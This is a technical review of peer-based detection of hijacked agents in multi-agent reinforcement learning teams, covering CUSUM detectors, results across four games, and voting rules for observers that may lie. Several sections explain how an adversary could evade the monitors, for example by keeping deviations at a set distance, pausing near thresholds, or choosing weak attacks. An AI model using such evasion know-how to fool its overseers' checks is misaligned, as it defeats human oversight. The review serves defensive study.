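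The second sum, c⁺, detects overly predictable victims, which the 2023 detector could not catch. If the adversary always makes the victim take the predicted action, the score is 0 and u is 1.41, so c⁺ grows by 0.91 per step and crosses 8 at step 9. This is the fastest c⁺ can grow, because no action scores above 0. A single action can raise c⁻ by any amount, because it can be arbitrarily far from the prediction.

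### Guarantees that no longer hold

CUSUM's reputation rests on theorems about independent measurements with known distributions. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986 Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal, meaning that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. The 2025 detector meets neither condition, because its scores are not likelihood ratios and are not independent.

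Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, study CUSUM when it sums a quantity other than the likelihood ratio. They require this quantity to be negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The detection delay then grows in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty for early alarms, divided by m₁υ₊, where m₁ is the sum's average growth per step after the change and υ₊ is larger when normal data rarely produce high sums.

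If the scores in the four-dimensional example were independent and the change rare, m₁ would be 2.68 and υ₊ about 0.67, for a product of 1.8 nats per step. A detector designed for the exact direction and size of the shift would accumulate 4.5 nats per step. A detector designed for an unknown attack therefore accumulates about 60% less evidence per step in this case.

If the scores were independent, the same υ₊ would guarantee that, with the threshold of 8, the average time to a false alarm from c⁻ is at least e^(0.67 × 8), or about 200 steps, the length of one Multiwalker episode. To guarantee 10,000 steps, the threshold would have to be about 13.8, and the three-unit shift would then take 5 or 6 steps to detect.

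These numbers are unreliable because the standardised errors can be dependent. The network predicts the teammate's actions from the observer's own history, and the teammate may see something the observer doesn't for several steps in a row. A healthy robot stepping over a stone out of its neighbour's sight would deviate from the prediction throughout, and c⁻ would add up the errors as if they were independent, although they all come from the same stone. The errors would be independent if the network also received all the teammate's earlier actions and its predictions were exact.

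The sum of 25 standardised scores has a standard deviation of 5 if the scores are independent, but about 13.6 if neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.8 that fades by the same factor with each further step. A threshold chosen for independent scores would then cause far more false alarms than intended. At each single step, the mean is still −d/2 and the variance is still d/2.

Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a 1998 theorem by the statistician Tze Leung Lai that establishes some optimality for dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio per step converges to a positive constant and large departures from it are rare. Applying the theorem requires knowing the distribution after the change, which they note people rarely do in practice. The theorem also concerns the limit of very rare false alarms, so it is a poor guide to a hunt that ends after 25 steps. Cooper and Meyn also allow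 some dependence, but the quantity they add uses a fixed number of recent observations, while a recurrent network can use all past observations.

Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are dependent and that deriving an optimal rule is infeasible. They justify CUSUM by its good results in experiments, so operators have to set the thresholds from recorded normal episodes.

### Results in four games

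Kazari and colleagues tested the detector against three attacks that were not designed to evade it: random actions, a gradient attack, and the action attack, which minimises the team's reward. The gradient attack starts from the victim's own action and changes each dimension by a small fixed amount, in the direction that lowers the value the victim's network assigns to the action. They also trained attacks to evade the detector. Each test used 500 episodes.

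The table shows the loss of team reward as a share of the loss the action attack causes in the same game. It also shows the AUC of the Gaussian detector and of the 2023 detector with bins.

| Game | Attack | Team reward (without attack) | Share of the worst loss | AUC, Gaussian | AUC, bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Action | −107.6 (−12.7) | 100% | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| Multiwalker | Random | −75.6 | 66% | 0.995 | 0.855 |
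| Multiwalker | Gradient | −42.7 | 32% | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Tag | Action | 64.9 (101.8) | 100% | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| Tag | Random | 68.1 | 91% | 0.843 | 0.893 |
| Tag | Gradient | 90.4 | 31% | 0.653 | 0.858 |
| World Comm | Action | 26.7 (37.6) | 100% | 0.995 | 0.821 |
| World Comm | Random | 30.4 | 66% | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| World Comm | Gradient | 34.7 | 27% | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball | Action | 83.1 (228.6) | 100% | 0.999 | 0.758 |
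| Pistonball | Random | 202.1 | 18% | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| Pistonball | Gradient | 215.1 | 9% | 0.581 | 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector was almost perfect against the action attack in all four games, with an AUC between 0.993 and 0.999. At a very low false positive rate, it raised an alarm in under 5 steps on average, and almost immediately in Multiwalker. Unlike the 2023 measure, this average covers only the episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. This hardly matters for an attack that the detector nearly always catches, but for other attacks it leaves out the worst cases, in which the detector never raised an alarm.

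The Gaussian detector beat the binned one in 8 of the 12 comparisons. The binned detector did better against the random and gradient attacks in Tag and World Comm. For the gradient attack, Kazari and colleagues suggest that a slight change can push an action into a neighboring bin, where the predicted probability may be much lower, while the Gaussian density barely changes.

The two detectors also differ in their decision rule, since the binned one averages over a window instead of using CUSUM. An appendix reports the Gaussian detector with window averaging, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. Against random actions the AUC was:

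| Game | Gaussian with CUSUM | Gaussian with window | Bins with window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.995 | 0.68 | 0.855 |
| Tag | 0.843 | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| World Comm | 0.677 | 0.55 | 0.713 |
| Pistonball | 0.997 | 0.83 | 0.970 |

Against random actions, the binned detector did better in every game when both detectors used the same kind of decision rule, so the Gaussian detector's lead in Multiwalker and Pistonball came from CUSUM. Against the action attack, the Gaussian detector kept its lead even when it used a window instead, scoring 0.97 to 0.99. A binned detector could also use CUSUM if it subtracted the expected score, which it can calculate at every step from its predicted probabilities. Kazari and colleagues did not test that combination, which might be the better choice when there are few dimensions.

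CUSUM's slack is difficult to tune. Against random actions in Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.85 with no slack, 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 and 0.55 with a slack of 1. The AUC probably fell at a slack of 1 because random actions shift the average score by between 0.5 and 1 standard deviation, which that slack cancels completely. The slack in the main results ranged from 0.05 in Pistonball to 0.75 in Tag. An operator without examples of attacks can measure how a given slack affects false alarms, but not which attacks it will cause CUSUM to miss.

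Replacing the full Gaussian with one that ignores correlations between action dimensions lowered the AUC against random actions from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker, from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag and from 0.67 to 0.55 in World Comm. Detectors based on Beta and Dirichlet distributions scored no higher than 0.54 in any of the three games, but they used window averaging. This accounts for much of the gap in World Comm, where the full Gaussian with a window reached only 0.55.

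When all observers of a teammate shared one predictor, the AUC against the action attack stayed at 0.994 or higher. Against random actions, the AUC rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm and fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag. Sharing reduces the number of predictors only modestly where agents observe just their immediate neighbours. For example, ten pistons in a row need 10 shared predictors instead of 18 separate ones.

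### Do only harmless attacks escape?

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with "very limited impact" on the team can partly escape detection, but their reward table supports a weaker claim. In each game, the most damaging of the three attacks was also the easiest to detect, and the gradient attack in Pistonball, which was detected with an AUC of 0.581, reduced the team's reward by only 6%.

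Other attacks did harm but were harder to detect. Random actions in World Comm reduced the team's reward by 19%, about two thirds of the worst loss, with a detection AUC of 0.677. Kazari and colleagues name this attack as an example of negligible harm. The gradient attack in Multiwalker lowered the reward from −12.7 to −42.7, almost a third of the worst loss, with an AUC of 0.674. In Tag, random actions did nearly as much harm as the trained adversary. Their detection AUC was 0.843, which is respectable but well below the scores above 0.99 for the action attack.

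More harmful attacks are not always easier to detect. In World Comm, the random attack did more than twice as much damage as the gradient attack but had a much lower AUC. In Pistonball, random actions did little damage but were almost always detected. The score measures how far an action is from the prediction, relative to the observer's uncertainty, and does not account for reward. Small deviations can do real harm in delicate tasks, which may include the one where walking robots must keep a package balanced.

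Moderate attacks also last longer. If the team evicts a victim after an alarm, it loses at most about 95 points to the action attack in Multiwalker before the attack ends. It loses 30 points per episode to an undetected gradient attack, so the total loss from that attack becomes larger in the fourth episode.

### When one Gaussian is a poor model

A Gaussian has a single peak, but a teammate's likely actions may form several. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and a healthy robot steers either fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), each half the time. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the most likely action under this model is to drive straight into the obstacle. An adversary who chooses that action gets the highest possible score. With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8, c⁺ would take 39 such steps to raise an alarm, whereas a model with two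 narrow peaks would flag the first step.

Kazari and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by comparing the average normal score with −d/2. The two were close, at −2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker, −2.490 against −2.5 in Tag, −4.441 against −4.5 in World Comm and −0.508 against −0.5 in Pistonball. But this is weak evidence about the shape of the distribution. Multiplying every predicted covariance matrix by c changes the average training loss to d log c + E[Σₖ yₖ²]/c plus a constant, which is lowest at c = E[Σₖ yₖ²]/d. Training therefore adjusts the scale until the average score on the training data is −d/2, whatever the true distribution. The robot at the obstacle also passes this check, since both of its normal actions score exactly −0.5. The variance of the score would be a better test, because it is 0 for this robot and would be ½ if the robot's actions were Gaussian.

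Kazari and colleagues accept that some environments will produce several peaks. They argue that the observer could then infer little from its own view about what the teammate sees, so detection by peers would be difficult anyway and a central detector with access to more observations might be necessary. Their argument holds when the robot has seen which side is clear and the observer has not. If an adversary then steers the robot into the blocked side, the observer considers the action normal, and a better-shaped distribution would not help.

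The argument fails when both agents see that both sides are clear and the robot's policy picks one at random. The observer's view is then as good as the victim's, and the only problem is that the prediction is a single Gaussian. A mixture of Gaussians would fix this. The normal score would no longer have a constant mean, but the observer could estimate its mean and variance at each step by sampling actions from the prediction and scoring them.

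In Tag and World Comm, the agents learned with a variant of DDPG, which learns deterministic policies. If the policies ran without added noise, any real spread in a teammate's predicted actions came from what the observer could not see. The expected score of −4.5 in World Comm corresponds to nine dimensions, so the victim there was presumably the leader, who always sees every agent, while its teammates do not. This difference may explain why the teammates so often failed to detect when the leader acted at random.

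## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the attacks in the last two sections took no account of the detector, so a detector's high score against them may show only that the adversary was careless. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, point out that standard classifiers often do badly at detecting attacks because attackers adapt to them. They model detection as a game in which the defender weighs correct detections against false alarms, and the attacker weighs the benefit of the attack against the penalty for getting caught.

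It is safest to assume that the adversary knows everything about the detector. Kazari and colleagues argued in 2023 that a detector that works against such an adversary should also work against one who knows less. Research on new attacks often tests detectors under easier conditions. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) ran the 2023 detector on several attacks and ranked the attacks' stealth by the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The attack that disturbed every agent's observations was the easiest to detect. A ranking like this compares attacks with one another, but it doesn't show how well the detector would perform against an attack built to evade it.

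### Expectedly undetectable attacks

Kazari and colleagues assume an adversary who knows every observer's alarm threshold and, at each step, every observer's prediction of the victim's action. In practice it would need copies of the predictors and access to the observers' histories. Let cᵢ(t) be the normality score that observer i gives the victim at step t, and βᵢ that observer's threshold. An attack is expectedly undetectable if

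E[cᵢ(t)] ≥ βᵢ for every observer i and every step t.

The adversary looks for the policy that minimises the team's expected discounted reward under these conditions. In MMM, the StarCraft battle with nine observers and up to 150 steps, there are up to 1,350 of them. Each score is also an average over earlier steps, so whether the adversary can afford an action now depends on what it did before. Kazari and colleagues consider this problem intractable and replace it with an easier one, which has a single condition per observer:

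E[zᵢ(1) + γzᵢ(2) + γ²zᵢ(3) + …] ≥ βᵢ/(1 − γ).

Here zᵢ is the score for a single step, and the right-hand side is what the sum would be if every step scored exactly βᵢ. Every expectedly undetectable attack meets this condition, for the following reasons:

1. The score cᵢ(t) is the average of zᵢ over a window, and windows laid end to end cover the first T steps for any T.
2. If the expected average is at least βᵢ in every window, it is also at least βᵢ over the first T steps.
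3. The discounted average of zᵢ is a weighted mean of these averages over the first T steps, with weights (1 − γ)²γᵀ⁻¹T that add up to 1.
4. The discounted average is therefore at least βᵢ too, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the condition.

In the easier problem, the adversary can choose any expectedly undetectable attack and possibly some others. Solving it exactly would find the most damaging of these attacks, and so give an upper limit on the damage from any expectedly undetectable attack.

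That limit may be far too high. Suppose the threshold is −0.7, γ is 0.9 and the detector averages over the whole episode. An adversary scores 0 for ten steps and −2 at every step after that. The discounted average is just above −0.7, so the easier problem allows the attack. But the detector's actual score drops to −0.75 at step 16 and keeps falling towards −2.

### How the adversary learns to be careful

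Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the easier problem if the adversary is penalised for looking suspicious. Its reward at each step becomes −R + Σ λᵢzᵢ, where R is the team's reward, zᵢ is the score from observer i and λᵢ sets the penalty for a low score. After each round of training, the method raises λᵢ if the attack violates observer i's condition and lowers it if the attack meets the condition with room to spare. In theory this converges to the optimum, provided that the scores are bounded, normal behaviour meets the conditions by a margin and each round of training finds a good enough policy.

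An invented choice between three actions, with one observer, shows the effect of the price:

| Action | Harm to the team | Score | Adversary's reward at λ = 0 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a teammate | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Arrive late | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Act normally | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The adversary blocks its teammate when the penalty for suspicion, λ, is 0, which is the action attack from the earlier sections. It arrives late when λ = 1 and behaves normally when λ = 5.

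### What the limit does not cover

The definition uses only the expected score, but an alarm depends on the actual score in each episode. Suppose again that the threshold is −0.7. An attack that scores −5 in 10% of episodes and −0.2 in the rest has an expected score of −0.68, so it counts as expectedly undetectable even though it raises an alarm in one episode out of ten. Another attack scores −0.3 in 60% of episodes and −1.5 in the rest. Its expected score is −0.78, so it doesn't meet the definition and the limit doesn't apply to it, even though it escapes detection in 60% of episodes. An operator therefore can't use this limit to find how much damage an adversary can do with an even chance of escaping.

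The limit also requires finding the exact optimum. A neural network trained to attack the team shows that at least as much damage as it causes is possible, but a better adversary might do more. Kazari and colleagues also trained their attacks at several fixed penalty weights, for 20,000 episodes each, rather than adjusting the weights to match a given threshold. They measured how damaging and how detectable each attack was, which is a useful stress test but does not certify a maximum loss.

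Damage here means lost team reward. The adversary that Zhu and colleagues study instead tries to cause safety violations, and it counts as stealthy if the task reward drops by no more than a set tolerance. If it faced peer detectors, it would have to solve the same kind of problem with safety violations in place of lost reward. The best attack could be quite different, and Kazari and colleagues don't test it in either of their detector papers.

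### The failure in Level-Based Foraging

In the 2023 experiments, the adversary had to behave more like the healthy victim to look normal, and the team then did better, as expected. This held in both StarCraft battles and in Tag. In the StarCraft battle MMM, an attack trained with an average penalty weight of 0.015 for looking abnormal still set off an alarm within ten steps on average, at a false positive rate near zero. At a weight of 0.025, the score no longer dropped sharply when the attack began.

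Level-Based Foraging was the exception. One adversary did as much damage there as the unrestricted action attack, but the observers detected it only about 20% of the time. The same detector had an AUC of 0.979 against the action attack, so the actions that made that attack detectable were evidently not needed to cause the damage.

If the team evicts a victim after an alarm, and each episode has an independent 20% chance of raising one, the adversary gets five episodes on average, compared with one if the team always detects the attack.

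Kazari and colleagues attribute this either to weakly related observations, as when a robot's teammate can't see an obstacle, or to a task that requires very precise cooperation.

To see how a need for precise cooperation can help an adversary, suppose two robots carry a crate for nine steps and set it down together at the tenth. At each step, one of them takes the expected action 90% of the time and hesitates otherwise, while its partner never hesitates. Hesitating does no harm until the last step, when it makes the crate fall and the team earns nothing. The healthy team therefore succeeds in 90% of episodes. An adversary now makes the unreliable robot act perfectly for nine steps and hesitate at the tenth:

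| | Healthy robot | Hijacked robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hesitations | 1 | 1 |
| Average score over the episode | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Episodes in which the team succeeds | 90% | 0% |

The adversary has destroyed the team's performance without changing the average anomaly score. Better observations wouldn't help the partner, because the healthy robot's hesitations are random and the partner's predictions are already as good as they can be.

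The robot's actions still contain evidence of the attack. A healthy robot gets through the first nine steps without hesitating in about 39% of episodes and hesitates at the tenth in 10%, so it does both in about 3.9%. Each attacked episode provides 3.25 nats of evidence, so two of them would take the odds of an attack from even to more than 600 to 1. The score fails to use this evidence because it weights every step equally and resets after each episode. An observer could give more weight to steps where a mistake does more harm, but it would first have to learn which steps those are.

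The two explanations overlap. If the healthy robot never hesitated and its partner knew this, a single hesitation would reveal the attack. A harmful deviation stays hidden only if it is small compared with the variation observers already expect. Researchers could test which explanation matters more in Level-Based Foraging by giving the predictors the victim's own observations. If detection improved greatly, weakly related observations would be the main cause.

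### Adaptive attacks on the Gaussian detector

In 2025, Kazari and colleagues repeated the exercise with continuous actions. The Gaussian detector also reacts to actions that fit the prediction too well, so they penalised the adversary for any difference between the score and its normal mean, in either direction. They trained two attacks per game, at a lower and a higher price. The table shows how much of the action attack's damage each one kept:

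| Game | Price λ | Team reward | Share of the action attack's damage | AUC, Gaussian | AUC, bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 5 | −96.9 | 89% | 0.929 | 0.818 |
| Multiwalker | 10 | −89.6 | 81% | 0.954 | 0.788 |
| Tag | 1 | 65.1 | 99% | 0.988 | 0.964 |
| Tag | 2 | 69.2 | 88% | 0.968 | 0.944 |
| World Comm | 0.5 | 27.8 | 90% | 0.992 | 0.754 |
| World Comm | 5 | 30.1 | 69% | 0.912 | 0.707 |
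| Pistonball | 1 | 95.5 | 91% | 0.907 | 0.711 |
| Pistonball | 2 | 139.3 | 61% | 0.876 | 0.658 |

The adversaries gave up between 1% and 39% of the damage and were still fairly easy to detect, with an AUC between 0.876 and 0.992. In most games, when the detector raised an alarm, it did so almost as quickly as under the action attack. No attack in these games combined full damage with a low detection rate, although one did in Level-Based Foraging.

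A detector with an AUC of 0.876 can still miss many attacks. If the scores in normal and attacked episodes followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 24% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector with an AUC of 0.992 would catch about 86%.

The adversaries also seem to have been poorly trained. In Tag, random actions reduced the team's reward to 68.1 and were detected with an AUC of 0.843. The attack trained with the higher detection penalty did slightly less damage, reducing the reward to 69.2, and was much easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.968. A well-trained adversary would not do worse than random actions on both damage and detectability. In Multiwalker, doubling the penalty reduced the damage as expected, but it made the attack easier to detect.

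The detector's formula suggests what a better adversary could try. In d dimensions, the normal mean of −d/2 is the score of any action that lies √d predicted standard deviations from the prediction. If the adversary keeps the victim at that distance at every step, the score always equals its normal mean and both CUSUM sums stay at zero. The slack w allows a little more, up to √(d + w√(2d)) standard deviations:

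| Game | Action dimensions | Slack | Deviation that never raises an alarm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball | 1 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Multiwalker | 4 | 0.5 | 2.33 |
| Tag | 5 | 0.75 | 2.72 |
| World Comm | 9 | 0.5 | 3.33 |

This holds in every episode and for any threshold above zero, so it is stronger stealth than the definition requires. A healthy agent's deviations point in different directions and tend to cancel, but the adversary can push the same way every time. This does less harm when the observers predict the victim closely, because even 3 standard deviations is then a tiny movement.

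To exploit this, the adversary would have to know each observer's prediction at every step and find an action at a permitted distance from all of them. The trained attacks clearly did not do this, or the detector's AUC against them would have been much lower. A second test on the average direction of the deviations would probably detect an adversary that keeps pushing the victim's actions the same way, though it could also flag healthy agents that react for several steps to something the observer cannot see.

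### A game with a known solution

In their paper on correlated equilibria, Kazari and colleagues study a simpler setting, where they can derive the best attack mathematically. A group of players plays the same game repeatedly. In each round, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution π and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its recommended action while the others follow theirs.

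The adversary takes over the mediator at some point and draws the recommendations from another distribution, τ. It wants to reduce the payoff of one player, the victim. All players keep following the recommendations, and the victim tries to detect the change from its own payoffs, the only ones it can observe. The adversary and the victim play a zero-sum game. The victim chooses when to raise the alarm and incurs a penalty C if the alarm is false. The adversary chooses τ and the starting time, and gains whatever the victim loses before the alarm.

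As in the coin example, when false alarms are rare the delay before detection is inversely proportional to D, the average evidence per round. The adversary therefore wants to cause as much loss as possible for a given D. The solution is to tilt the normal distribution towards low payoffs:

τ_θ(u) = π(u)e^(−θu) / Σₘ π(m)e^(−θm).

Here u is the victim's payoff, m runs over all possible payoffs, and θ sets the strength of the attack. At θ = 0 the attack has no effect, and as θ grows the victim gets its worst payoff more often.

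One of the paper's test games is an extended version of Chicken with three actions per player. The victim normally earns 6.08 per round on average. At θ = 0.07, the probabilities of its payoffs change as follows:

| Payoff | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 7 | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The average payoff falls by about 0.5, and each round gives the victim only 0.017 nats of evidence.

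Weak attacks do the most total damage before they are detected. For small θ, the loss per round is proportional to θ and the evidence per round to θ². Halving θ halves the loss per round but makes detection take four times as long, so the total loss doubles. With unlimited time, the adversary would choose an attack too weak to notice and continue it forever. To avoid this, Kazari and colleagues require the attack to cause the victim an average loss of at least ε per round. The adversary's best choice is then the weakest attack that meets this requirement.

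The victim doesn't know θ, so it uses a generalised CUSUM test. The test runs an ordinary CUSUM against the weakest permitted attack and also checks whether the total payoff over the last one, two, three or more rounds is suspiciously low. These extra checks catch stronger attacks sooner. In the limit of very rare false alarms, no other test does better against the tilted family.

In the Chicken simulations, with ε = 0.5 and one false alarm in 50,000 rounds, detection took around 500 rounds and the best attack reduced the victim's total payoff by about 250. Attacks with θ = 0.09 and θ = 0.1 were detected sooner and did less damage. If the players meet for exactly 500 rounds, an attack too weak to meet the requirement reduces the payoff by less than 250 even if it is never detected. The expected loss is then at most about 8% of the victim's normal payoff of 3,040. Neither of the peer detectors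 provides a comparable bound on the loss.

### Limits of the solution

The result for the adversary covers every fixed distribution that lowers the victim's average payoff by at least ε per round, but the result for the victim covers only the tilted family. Kazari and colleagues warn that an adversary who knows the test might do more damage with a distribution outside that family. The advantage is probably small when false alarms are rare, because the test uses only sums of payoffs, and any fixed distribution with the same average loss should trigger the alarm about as fast.

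A bigger weakness is that the distribution has to stay fixed once the attack begins. An adversary who can calculate the victim's running sums could pause the attack whenever the sums approach the threshold and resume once they fall. Rani and Franceschetti allow an adversary to switch its attack on and off, but their condition depends only on the long-run share of time it spends attacking, not on how it times the pauses.

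The larger simulation uses a standard model of road traffic in Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 road links. Each of 528 players moves goods between two points by one of five routes. This gives 5⁵²⁸ possible combinations, too many to compute an exact equilibrium, so Kazari and colleagues used a learning algorithm to approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players have no reason to opt out before they hear their recommendation. They sorted the victim's payoffs into 1,000 bins and required a loss of at least 0.1 per round, about 2% of its average payoff. The test again detected the attacks promptly and limited the damage, including damage from a randomly chosen distribution outside the family.

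This shows that the test tolerates an approximate equilibrium. It is weaker evidence for their claim that the method scales to real applications, because the victim still monitors a single stream of payoffs. Having 528 players makes the equilibrium harder to compute but doesn't make the detector's task much harder.

Control of one team member differs from this game in several ways:

| | Corrupted mediator | Control of one victim's actions |
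|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | The recommendations sent to the players | The actions of one agent |
| Who detects the attack | The victim, from its own payoffs | Teammates, from the victim's actions |
| Normal behaviour | A known, fixed distribution | A learned prediction that changes with the situation |
| Effect of one step on the next | None | Actions change what everyone encounters later |

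The victim in the game can trust its payoffs and its own detector, but a hijacked agent may not be able to. Kazari and colleagues describe the game as a special case of the Dec-POMDP and a first step, because nobody has an analytical method for the general contest between attacker and defender in a team with learned policies.

The advantage of weak attacks may well carry over to learned teams, because it depends only on loss growing more slowly than evidence as an attack gets stronger. Both peer detectors make such attacks easier by discarding their evidence at the end of each episode. In Tag, an attack that takes more than 25 steps to detect would usually go unnoticed, no matter how many hunts it spoils. Keeping the CUSUM sums between hunts would give the observers more time, but would require setting the thresholds again for much longer runs.

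## Combining observers when some may be wrong or compromised

Both peer detectors give each observer its own score and alarm. A team with several observers therefore needs a rule for combining their alarms into one decision about a suspect, and the rule has to work even if some observers make mistakes or are controlled by the adversary.

### Who can watch whom

Peer detection needs at least one teammate who can follow each agent's actions, and Kazari and colleagues also assume that an agent's set of observers never changes. Each predator in Tag has two observers, and each unit in the StarCraft battle MMM has nine. In Pistonball and Multiwalker, agents observe only their immediate neighbours, so the agent at each end of the row has only one observer. If the adversary controls that observer too, no honest agent observes the end agent.

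The assumption of a fixed set of observers may not hold for a team that moves around. The StarCraft victim in Lin and colleagues' attack left its team and hid, which could also take it out of its teammates' sight because units see only a limited distance. Observers can also die during the battle. A team could treat a long absence itself as suspicious, but it would need to learn how long uncompromised teammates stay out of view.

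### One alarm or several

One alarm was enough in Kazari and colleagues' tests, but they mention requiring alarms from at least u observers as an alternative.

Suppose nine observers each have a false positive rate of 1% and make independent errors. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%. The chance of exactly one is 9 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸ = 8.3%, which leaves 0.34% for two or more. Requiring at least two alarms instead of one therefore cuts the team's false positive rate by a factor of 25.

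In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. All nine observers judge the same actions, so if a healthy teammate does something unusual, many may raise an alarm at once. Their predictors also learned from the same episodes. The next table compares independent errors with two other cases. In the middle column, half of each observer's false alarms come from events that trigger every observer, and in the last column all do.

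| Alarms required | Independent errors | Half of the false alarms shared | All false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 0.59% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.50% | 1% |

Correlation reduces false alarms under the one-alarm rule and increases them under the stricter rules. In the middle column, the rate is at least 0.5% under any voting rule, because all nine observers are wrong together 0.5% of the time.

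A stricter rule also misses more attacks unless the observers lower their own standards. For a fair comparison, hold the team's false positive rate at 1% and let each observer choose its threshold to match. Suppose that each observer alone has an AUC of 0.876, that its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and that errors are independent in normal and attacked episodes:

| Alarms required | False positive rate of each observer | Attacks each observer catches | Attacks the team catches |
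|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 8% | 51% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 32% | 83% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 51% | 92% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, a majority vote is far better than the one-alarm rule. But if all nine observers had identical scores, every rule would catch the same 24% that one observer catches alone. A real team lies between these two cases, and it can find out where by counting how often several observers raise false alarms together in recorded normal episodes. For given thresholds, the one-alarm rule is the fastest, since a team that requires u alarms has to wait for the u-th observer to raise one.

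In the coin example, a shared error limits how much evidence extra observers add. One observer whose prediction is right 90% of the time gets 0.51 nats of evidence per step. Nine observers with independent copies of the coin could together work out the true result almost perfectly, but they would get only 0.80 nats per step rather than nine times 0.51. This is because the healthy victim misreads the coin about 5% of the time, and all nine observers then see the same mismatch.

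### Limiting false accusations without assuming independence

A team can also limit its false alarms without knowing how the errors are correlated. *Betting on Equilibrium* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how to do this for players in a game, and *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* contains an early version of the test. For each possible departure from normal play, the test keeps an imaginary stake that starts at 1. Each round, it multiplies the stake by a number that averages at most 1 under normal play. As with the likelihood ratio in the coin example, the chance that a given stake ever reaches b under normal play is at most 1/b.

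With m stakes running at once, the test raises an alarm when any of them reaches m/α. Each stake has at most an α/m chance of causing a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm is at most α, however the stakes are correlated and however long the test runs.

In a team of ten there are 90 pairs of observer and suspect. At α = 5%, a guarantee that covers the whole team requires each stake to reach 1,800, compared with 20 for a single pair. The extra evidence needed is ln 90 = 4.5 nats, which takes only about 9 more steps at 0.51 nats per step.

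Gauthier and colleagues also offer a less strict rule, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are false (counted as zero when no accusations are made). If k stakes have each reached m/(kα), the test accepts all k accusations. In the team of ten, a single accusation still needs a stake of 1,800, but nine simultaneous ones need only 200 each, so observers who agree lower the threshold for one another, much as in a vote.

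The experiment used a game with two players, two actions each and two weak deviations. Over 300 runs, the strict rule raised its first alarm after 1,765 rounds on average and the less strict one after 1,545. This improvement of about 12% depends on having several true deviations to detect, because with only one, the first alarm needs the same stake under either rule.

The payoff-based version of the test can detect a departure from equilibrium and still point to the wrong player. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose an adversary makes one player always choose rock while the other keeps choosing at random. The honest player could gain by switching to paper, so the stake on that switch grows. The hijacked player's opponent is still random, so the hijacked player has nothing to gain by switching and its stakes do not grow steadily.

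The version for games with changing states avoids this problem by multiplying the likelihood ratios of each player's own actions. This requires knowing the state and the player's normal policy. In a partially observed team, an observer has only a learned prediction of its teammate, and errors in that prediction can break the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover an observer that invents its stake.

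### Observers that lie

A compromised agent can accuse healthy teammates or keep silent about a real victim. Suppose that n observers watch a suspect, up to f of them lie, and the honest ones never make a mistake:

1. All f liars can accuse a healthy agent. To prevent a conviction, the rule must require u ≥ f + 1 alarms.
2. If the suspect is a real victim, all f liars can stay silent. The n − f honest observers must then supply all u alarms, so n − f ≥ u.
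3. Combining the two conditions gives n ≥ 2f + 1.

Tolerating one lying observer therefore requires at least three observers and a rule that flags an agent only when at least two of them raise an alarm. With only two observers, the liar can get any agent flagged if one alarm is enough, and can keep a compromised victim from being flagged by staying silent if two are required.

If up to a of the honest observers miss an attack and up to b of them accuse a healthy agent by mistake, the requirements rise to u ≥ f + b + 1 and n ≥ 2f + a + b + 1. For example, one liar, one missed detection and one mistaken accusation require at least five observers.

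The count is slightly lower if the victim is itself one of the liars. Suppose the adversary controls at most c agents in total. All c can accuse a healthy teammate, so u must be at least c + 1. But only c − 1 of them can be among a victim's observers, so n ≥ 2c is enough. If everyone can watch everyone else, this means a team of 2c + 1, in which the honest agents have a majority. For the games in this literature, with perfect honest observers, the limits are:

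| Game | Fewest observers of any agent | Most liars among a victim's observers | Most compromised agents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistonball, Multiwalker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tag | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| World Comm | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Detection in Pistonball and Multiwalker cannot tolerate even one observer that reports falsely, because a rule that requires two alarms can never flag the agent at the end of the row.

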